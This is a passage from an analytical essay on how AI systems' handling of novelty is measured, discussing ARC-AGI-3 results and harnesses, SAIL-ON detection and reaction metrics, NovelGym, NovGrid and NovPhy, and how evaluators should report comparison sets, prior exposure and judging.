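Models soon scored highly on the held-out games too. The ARC Prize Foundation's official *Results* table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.78% in July.

Part of this jump comes from a change in the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results on the semi-private games for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Faisal's (2026) news report, *ARC Prize 2026*, gives Standard scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. These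 Standard scores are still much higher than July's, but they aren't close to 100%.

A low score therefore doesn't have to mean that the games were too novel. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) were retained reasoning and compression of the history. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol could work out part of a game and then lose the reasoning behind it, a bit like parcel carrier A with its memory repeatedly wiped.

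Which harnesses should count is a question about developers. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out any harness that someone made for the benchmark or built with knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use.

The Foundation's evidence that purpose-built harnesses don't generalize is mixed, though. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation concludes that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But the game on which Claude scored 97.1% wasn't among the original three, so in that case success did carry over.

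Entries in the yearly competition run offline on the fully private games, so the games can't leak through companies' servers. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, in which agents use short runs of actions to test guesses about a game and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. This entry reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

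Designers built these entries specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so they foresaw the kind of game but not the individual games. The official leaderboard tests more general systems, but on games that are somewhat more likely to have leaked.

### Is a secret game new, or only unpublished?

Keeping a game secret does not make it novel. If an evaluator made a slightly altered copy of Tetris and kept it secret, it would hardly be novel to anyone who has played Tetris. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also had secret puzzles, and the Foundation itself thinks that models overfitted to them.

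The ARC-AGI-3 games may also no longer have been unforeseen by the autumn. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper compares its official test to one taken by a person who walks into the testing center with no prior knowledge of the benchmark. That comparison was reasonable in March, but by the end of July OpenAI had published an article about how to get better scores on the benchmark. Companies could by then have trained their models on thousands of imitation games, and outsiders cannot check whether they did. The semi-private games had also been passing through companies' servers for months. None of this is evidence that anyone cheated, but a developer who knows the format, the scoring and the sort of reasoning required has foreseen a lot about the games.

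The opposing argument is that these games are new in ways beyond being unpublished. The designers chose mechanics that differ from those of the public games, and their program-length check would give the same result even if every game were on the internet. The people who took the test had also played other games before, so if general familiarity with games ruled out novelty, these games wouldn't have been novel to them either.

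The models' play also suggests that they learn during the game. With a harness that let it run code, Astra began one maze-like game by writing a program to find routes. It later added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. An agent that remembered the game would have had little reason to work like this. Astra's efficiency is harder to interpret, because it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter, which could be due to fast learning, practice on similar games or both.

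Secrecy keeps a game new for longer, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for novelty. It isn't necessary because a game published today is new to a model that finished training yesterday. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data predate the release of ARC-AGI-3 score at most 30% in the basic harness, and even the public games were presumably new to those models. It isn't sufficient because a secret game can still be familiar, as the Tetris copy shows.

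A secret test can be novel in a stronger sense than being unpublished, but only if it also differs enough from what the developers prepared for. Measuring that difference would require both the test games, which the Foundation keeps private, and the training data, which the companies keep private. Reviewers therefore have the same problem they had with SAIL-ON.

The most plausible reading of the scores is that each held-out game was new to the models, but the general type of game was no longer new to the developers by late 2026. The models still had to work out unfamiliar rules, which is a real achievement. It is less clear how far this ability extends. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls its robustness the key question and expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. The Foundation says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and don't represent the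 complexity of the real world. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release a successor in early 2027 with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

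## Designing and scoring tests of adaptation

Every model that takes ARC-AGI-3 plays games from the same secret set. An evaluator who treats novelty as a difference between two environments would design any test this way, choosing one change, testing every agent on it and comparing the results. An evaluator who treats novelty as a gap in knowledge first has to find out what each agent knows, then choose a change that is new to it, so different agents may need different changes.

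One change in NovelGym, a testbed by Goel and colleagues, flips the grid. An agent that relies on a fixed map then walks to the wrong place, while one with a LiDAR sensor, which scans its surroundings with lasers, finds its way as before. An evaluator can learn from this test which agent copes better with the flip, but not which is better at adapting, because the LiDAR agent didn't need to adapt.

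Suppose she gives the agents different changes, flipping the layout for the map agent and shortening the range of the LiDAR agent's beams. The map agent recovers after 10 games and the LiDAR agent after 50. Either the LiDAR agent is slower to adapt or its change was harder, and she can't tell which without a measure of difficulty that works for both agents. Goel and colleagues suggest comparing each agent with one that has similar capabilities but no mechanism for handling novelty. That makes the comparison within each pair fair, but it doesn't provide a common scale for comparing the two pairs.

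### A chest that didn't count

NovelGym's results show how easily a definition can shift during scoring. The agents must make a pogo stick, as in the group's earlier work. Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, hybrid and transfer, each with and without a curiosity module. The hybrid agents follow a plan and start learning by trial and error only when an action in the plan fails. The transfer agents learn the whole task by trial and error over 4 million steps, then continue training after the change.

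In one test, Goel and colleagues added to the grid a chest that gives the agent every ingredient it needs. The hybrid agents kept following their old plan, which still worked. The researchers left the hybrid agents' results for this test blank and marked the chest as not a novelty for them.

That doesn't fit the paper's definition, because nothing suggests that the hybrid agents had met the chest before or could have derived it. They didn't react to it, so the results table reflects the agents' reactions instead of their knowledge. This matters little here, since even the transfer agents became only slightly faster with the chest. But if evaluators routinely left out changes that an agent ignored, they would also leave out the opportunities it missed.

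### The SAIL-ON trial

A trial in SAIL-ON is a sequence of instances, such as games to play or images to classify. The first instances are of the familiar kind. The evaluators then introduce a change without telling the agent, and the change lasts until the end of the trial. A competent baseline agent that can't adapt goes through the same trial. The evaluators repeat the trial many times and vary when the change happens.

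Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. The agent gets one attempt at each instance. It also reports its estimated probability that the world has changed, and chooses the threshold above which its report counts as a detection. The evaluators reset the agent to its initial state after every trial, because otherwise the change would be new to the agent's experience only in the first trial.

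The researchers further assume that no agent has trained on instances from the changed world. The change therefore counts as novel under two definitions. The environment changes in the same way for every agent, and the reset and the assumption about training ensure that the change is also new to each agent's experience. If an agent did encounter the change in training, the change would be new to the world but not to that agent, and the agent's scores would be hard to interpret.

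Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that agents should be antifragile, like an immune system that gets better at dealing with threats after meeting some. A test that resets the agent's memory after each trial can't measure whether one change prepares the agent for the next.

Holder and colleagues list the program's metrics. Three of them concern detection:

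- Correctly detected trials are the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it happens and not before.
- False positives are the share of trials in which the agent reports a change at least once before it happens.
- Detection delay is the number of changed instances that pass before the agent reports the change, averaged over the correctly detected trials.

The others concern how well the agent performs its task. If *P* is average performance, such as the share of games won, then

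reaction performance = *P*(agent, after) / *P*(baseline, before)

task improvement = *P*(agent, after) / (*P*(agent, after) + *P*(baseline, after)).

Evaluators calculate reaction performance over all the changed instances or just the first 10%. For task improvement, they also use the last 10%, which shows the agent's final performance.

Standard measures of accuracy don't work well for detecting changes in this setting. Suppose one agent reports a change on every instance from the start and another never reports one. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers before and after the change, gives both 0.5 although neither has detected anything, whereas the percentage of correctly detected trials is 0% for both. In an experiment by Pinto and colleagues, one agent scored at least 0.93 on all the standard measures for one change, even though it raised a false alarm in 16% of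 the trials.

Scores from different documents are not always directly comparable because the formulas differ. To measure reaction performance, Holder and colleagues divide the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it, while Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's performance by the sum of the two. If an agent wins 60% of games after the change and the baseline won 80% before it, the agent scores 0.75 by the first formula and 0.43 by the second. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* uses the first formula but takes the agent's performance from the last 100 instances.

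### Scoring an agent that never notices

Suppose three agents each win 80% of their games before a change. Afterward, the baseline agent wins 30%, the adaptive agent averages 60%, and the robust agent still wins 80%. The adaptive agent detects the change in 90 of 100 trials, raises a false alarm in 5 and misses it in 5. The robust agent never reports a change.

| | Baseline | Adaptive | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
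| Performance before | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Performance after | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Reaction performance | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Task improvement | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Correctly detected trials | – | 90% | 0% |
| False positives | – | 5% | 0% |

The robust agent scores best on performance but has the worst possible score for correct detection. Its detection delay is undefined because it has no correctly detected trials to average over.

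If novelty is a difference between environments, the robust agent faced 100 novelties and missed them all, so it scores 0%. But suppose it had trained under both sets of rules, as parcel carrier A did with the two fuel prices. If novelty depends on experience, none of its trials contained a novelty, and 0% would be the wrong score because it was right to report none.

Whether evaluators count silence as correct can change which agent ranks first. Suppose they average correct detection and reaction performance into one grade, giving the adaptive agent 0.83 and the robust agent 0.50. Counting the robust agent's silence as correct raises its grade to 1.00 and puts it first, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

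An agent can also be robust to a change it hasn't encountered before. Holder and colleagues found that some agents coped because their approach didn't depend on the details that had changed. The LiDAR agent copes for the same reason. If novelty is relative to experience and the agent has never been in the flipped layout, the flip is novel and failing to report it is a miss. If novelty depends on what the agent can derive, the answer is less clear, because without a map it couldn't have derived the old layout either. An evaluator therefore needs to know why an agent didn't report a change, and can't learn this from the scores.

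SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* distinguishes two conditions, "System Detection" and "Given Detection". In "Given Detection", the evaluators presumably tell the agent when the change happens, so a failure to notice it can't lower the agent's performance. This is a good way to measure adaptation separately from detection, but it doesn't show whether an agent that is robust to the change had anything to detect.

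### Detection without adaptation, and the reverse

Holder and colleagues conclude from the program that how well agents performed after a change did not directly depend on how accurately they detected it. The teams also developed ways for agents to characterize a novelty, but these didn't significantly help the agents adapt. The paper gives no figures for either lesson, but the experiment by Pinto and colleagues includes a clear example.

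Two agents played Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The test covered 18 kinds of change to the game, with 50 trials for each. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal games, then 100 changed ones. For one change, agent A detected the novelty correctly in 84% of trials but scored nothing in the changed games. Agent B detected the same change in every trial and did much better than the baseline. In the last ten games of a trial, its share of the two agents' combined performance was 0.74.

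B's good performance in the changed games probably didn't depend on detecting the change, and B may have been robust to the change rather than adapting to it. Pinto and colleagues also compared B's first ten changed games with its last ten, and B played equally well in both. They point out that a flat score like this can mean either that an agent never adjusted or that it adjusted immediately. But B took about eight games on average to report the change, so it had usually played most of the first ten before it reported anything.

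*NovGrid* separates robustness from learning. Evaluators put an agent trained before the change into the changed world without letting it adapt, and measure how much better it does than an agent that acts at random, which the paper calls resilience. They then measure performance again after one episode and after long training. In an example where a door needs a different key than before, the agent scored 0.22 after one episode and needed about 300,000 more training steps before its performance levelled off. In the worked example above, the robust agent would score highly on resilience and the adaptive agent wouldn't.

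Detection is still useful when a system can't adapt by itself, because the system can report the change and ask a person for help. Holder and colleagues also distinguish games from tasks like image recognition. An agent playing a game gets feedback whenever it acts, but an agent that classifies images has to request labels for unfamiliar ones, so it first has to detect which ones are unfamiliar.

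### Invisible changes and false alarms

Some changes are imperceptible, like the new fuel price for parcel carrier C. If 20 of 100 trials use changes that an agent's sensors can't register, even a perfect detector can earn only 80% on merit. An agent with better sensors could get 100%, so the difference in scores would reflect their sensors. Scoring detection also makes it part of the task, and Boult and colleagues note that such a requirement turns even a hidden change with no other effect on the task into a nuisance novelty.

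An agent may also "detect" an imperceptible change by luck. In the Angry Birds experiment, the change always came after 10 to 20 games. A timer that raised the alarm at game 21 would have detected every change with no false positives. If the changes were evenly spread over that range, its average delay would have been about five games. In the cases Pinto and colleagues report, Agent B's delays ranged from 4.3 to 52.9 games. There is no sign that anyone exploited this, and the agents weren't told how many normal games to expect. Evaluators could still guard against it by including some trials without a change.

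Faux novelties distort the scores in the other direction. Suppose parcel carrier B's gauge has a 2% chance of giving a wild reading in any instance, and B reports a change whenever this happens. One early report spoils a trial, so B would lose about 18% of its trials with 10 unchanged instances and about 33% with 20. An agent like B therefore gets a worse score when the evaluators make it wait longer. Pinto and colleagues say their detection measures are independent of the number of unchanged instances, which is true of the formulas but not of the scores such an agent gets.

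Real sensors often cause this problem. Doctor and colleagues describe how an underwater robot built in a simple simulator tends to struggle in the open sea. In the simulator, every change in its readings reflected a meaningful change in the world, but at sea many different readings can mean effectively the same thing. The robot therefore constantly reports discrepancies and replans, and it can freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its operators. In one such case, the solution was to simplify the sensor data with bounding boxes before the planner used it, which in effect gave the robot a coarser measure of difference.

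Scoring such cases separately makes it easier for evaluators to follow Boult and colleagues' advice to avoid them or account for them. Evaluators could record that no report was possible in C, and ask whether the report in B was reasonable given what the gauge showed.

### Which change is harder?

Evaluators who want to give different agents different changes need to know how hard each change is. Holder and colleagues say that there is no clear way to measure this in advance and that difficulty depends heavily on the abilities of the agent. NovelGym's results illustrate how heavily. These are the average numbers of training steps that the two agents without curiosity modules needed to adapt:

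| Change | Hybrid agent | Transfer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trees can be broken only with an axe | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| The agent must keep one square away from the trader | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the oak logs | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,200 |

No single ranking of the four changes by difficulty could be right for both agents. The fence was the easiest change for the hybrid agent and by far the hardest for the transfer agent, while the fire was the hardest for the hybrid agent and nearly the easiest for the transfer agent. Goel and colleagues write that the hybrid agents adapted faster to all the changes, but their figures for the fire contradict this.

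Detection may be more predictable than adaptation. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021) tried to calculate how hard it is to notice a hidden change in a given Angry Birds level. They considered objects that look normal but behave differently, such as wooden blocks that are too bouncy. A player can notice the change only by making the object move in a way that reveals it. For example, a change in friction shows when a block slides, but not when it falls.

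Their program works out which objects a bird can hit directly, which other objects would then move, and whether any of those movements would reveal the change. It calculates two numbers from this:

- The first is based on the share of available targets that reveal nothing. If there are five targets and two of them reveal the change, the share is 3/5. The program divides this by the number of birds, so with three birds the result is 0.2. If no target reveals anything, the program adds 1, simulates the most informative shot and repeats the calculation for the next bird.
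- The second assumes that the player always takes the most informative shot. It is the number of such shots that fail before one reveals the change, divided by the number of birds.

The difficulty of the level is the average of the two numbers. Suppose the player has three birds. None of the targets for the first bird reveals the change, but half of the targets for the second do, including the most informative one. The first number is then (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 and the second is 1/3, so the difficulty is about 0.42. If the player can't reveal the change with any bird, the difficulty is 1.

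The researchers generated 100 levels for each of three changes: pigs that fall more slowly, wood that bounces more and stone that is harder to destroy. They sorted each set into easy, medium and hard thirds and picked 15 levels in total. Twenty volunteers practiced on ten normal levels, then played each of the 15 levels once. They said whether they had noticed anything new and described what it was, so the researchers could check that they had noticed the actual change.

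For all three changes, the share of players who noticed was highest on the easy levels and lowest on the hard ones. With the slowly falling pigs, everyone noticed on the easy levels and nobody did on the hard ones. The number of shots players needed also mostly matched the predictions. The exception was the tougher stone, where players needed fewer shots on medium levels than on easy ones. Pinto and colleagues observed that some players had noticed the change early but kept shooting to make sure.

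This is encouraging, but 15 levels across nine combinations of change and difficulty average fewer than two per combination, so one unusual level could have affected the result a lot. The calculation also ignores the size of the change, so it would give the same difficulty whether a block became twice or three times as heavy.

Pinto and colleagues call their measure agent-independent because they calculate it without data from agents. But they assume an agent that knows exactly how every normal object moves and notices any deviation, and they calculate how hard it is for that agent to get evidence of the change. A beginner who doesn't know how fast pigs normally fall would find every level harder. The measure doesn't depend on any actual agent because it is relative to an ideal one, much like the CartPole measure of dissimilarity.

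*Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) uses the way a change alters the space of solutions to a known task to estimate how hard the change is to adapt to. On average, agents that could adapt passed less often when the predicted difficulty was higher. This average can help in planning a test, but it can't show which of two changes, such as a fence or a fire, will be harder for a particular agent.

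### Complexity and difficulty

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with the complexity of the whole domain. It uses "complexity" for the space of possibilities in a domain and "difficulty" for the challenge a specific novelty poses within that space. A reliable measure of complexity would help evaluators compare results from different domains, such as Monopoly and Minecraft.

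Doctor and colleagues divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which is independent of the agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. Intrinsic complexity includes the number and variety of objects in the environment and of paths to a solution. Extrinsic complexity differs between agents. For example, a rock in the way hardly affects a bulldozer but is a serious obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner. Doctor and colleagues argue that measuring only one part gives a skewed result.

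A more complex environment doesn't always make a task harder. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex because it introduces a new kind of object, but if the boulder blocks a wrong turn, the maze becomes easier to solve. A self-driving car operates in a far more complex environment than a chess player, yet driving forward one meter is easier than beating a strong opponent.

To estimate difficulty, Doctor and colleagues propose measures of dimensionality, sparsity and diversity, and demonstrate them on several domains. They say such measures could lead to predictions of how hard a new environment will be for an AI system. Lawrence Holder co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 retrospective that found no clear way to measure difficulty in advance. The work seems to have produced a better description of domains, but not yet the common scale that an evaluator would need to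 give each agent its own change.

### People and agents in NovPhy

Gamage and colleagues (2024) compared people with AI agents in NovPhy, their testbed based on Angry Birds. They combined eight changes, one for each of SAIL-ON's types of novelty, with five physical situations, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. They designed every changed task so that the player has to deal with the change to succeed and the solution differs from the one that worked before.

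This design is meant to stop an agent from succeeding by ignoring the change, so that merely robust agents don't get credit for adapting. But as Gamage and colleagues acknowledge, it makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working. They suggest testing detection in separate trials where the old solution still works.

The 47 human participants weren't experienced players. Each did ten trials, with one to four normal tasks and then four changed ones. Of the 11 agents, three followed hand-written strategies, seven were learning agents or versions of them, and one acted at random. The agents got 40 changed tasks per trial, and the learning agents also had the advantage of being told when the change occurred.

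People detected the change correctly in 96% of trials, usually in the first changed task. The best agent at detection averaged about 45%. For adaptation, Gamage and colleagues looked at the second half of the changed tasks, which meant the last two for people and the last 20 for agents. These are the pass rates for people and for the best agent on four of the changes:

| Change | People | Best agent |
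|---|---|---|
| Some objects have a new color | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gravity points upward | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| The slingshot is on the right side instead of the left | 0.97 | 0.00 |

People did better than the agents on every change except the magnetic wood, where two learning agents overtook them. Even there, the agents did worse than people over the same number of tasks.

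The zeros for the slingshot are less informative than they look. The agents that adapted best elsewhere aimed with the testbed's trajectory planner, which calculates shots for the normal setting. Gamage and colleagues explain that to adapt to this change or to upward gravity, these agents would have had to adjust the planner, which they didn't do. The random agent, which shot without aiming, had the best result under upward gravity, at 0.03. People had no such planner and could shoot the other way, so the slingshot change was a very different problem for them.

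NovPhy also contains evidence that an agent can detect novelty by luck. When the wood became magnetic, the random agent detected the change correctly in 55% of trials, more often than any agent with a hand-written strategy. Gamage and colleagues say that it reports novelty at random points in a trial because it plays randomly.

The human results partly support SAIL-ON's lesson about detection. In one task, an upward air current became stronger and players needed to change their aim slightly. People detected this change less often than any other, and whether they detected it made no difference to how well they adapted. In some other tasks, people who took longer to notice the change tended to adapt less well.

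Holder and colleagues repeated in 2025 that humans were still superior, but they based this on NovPhy, whose agents included no large language models. Such models now do well on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap NovPhy found between people and agents shouldn't be taken as a description of current AI. But the two tests are too different for us to predict from ARC-AGI-3 results how those models would do with an upside-down Angry Birds.

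### What a test report should state

A score for handling novelty is hard to interpret unless the evaluators also report four choices and facts. In the parcel simulation, they could do it like this:

- **Comparison set:** We compare the environment with the original simulation, in which every step burns one unit of fuel.
- **Measure of difference:** Any change in the rules counts as novel, however small. An unusual layout of squares does not.
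- **Prior exposure:** A trained with red squares at three units. B and C did not. We reset all three agents after each trial, and C has no fuel gauge.
- **Judge:** The simulator's log determines when the change happened. A report counts as correct only if the agent makes it after that point and identifies fuel use as the thing that changed.

The requirement to identify what changed is stricter than SAIL-ON's rule for correct detection, which lets an agent get credit for reporting a change for the wrong reason. Pinto, Xue and colleagues could require this because their players described what they had seen. For agents that can't describe anything, evaluators would have to rely on the timing of the report and on control trials.

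Prior exposure will often be the hardest item to fill in. When a company hasn't disclosed what its model trained on, "unknown" is the right entry, and readers can interpret the score accordingly. When the entry is complete, they can also rescore the test under another definition. A reader who counts only changes new to an agent's experience can leave out A's trials, and one who also requires that the agent be able to perceive the change can leave out C's as well.
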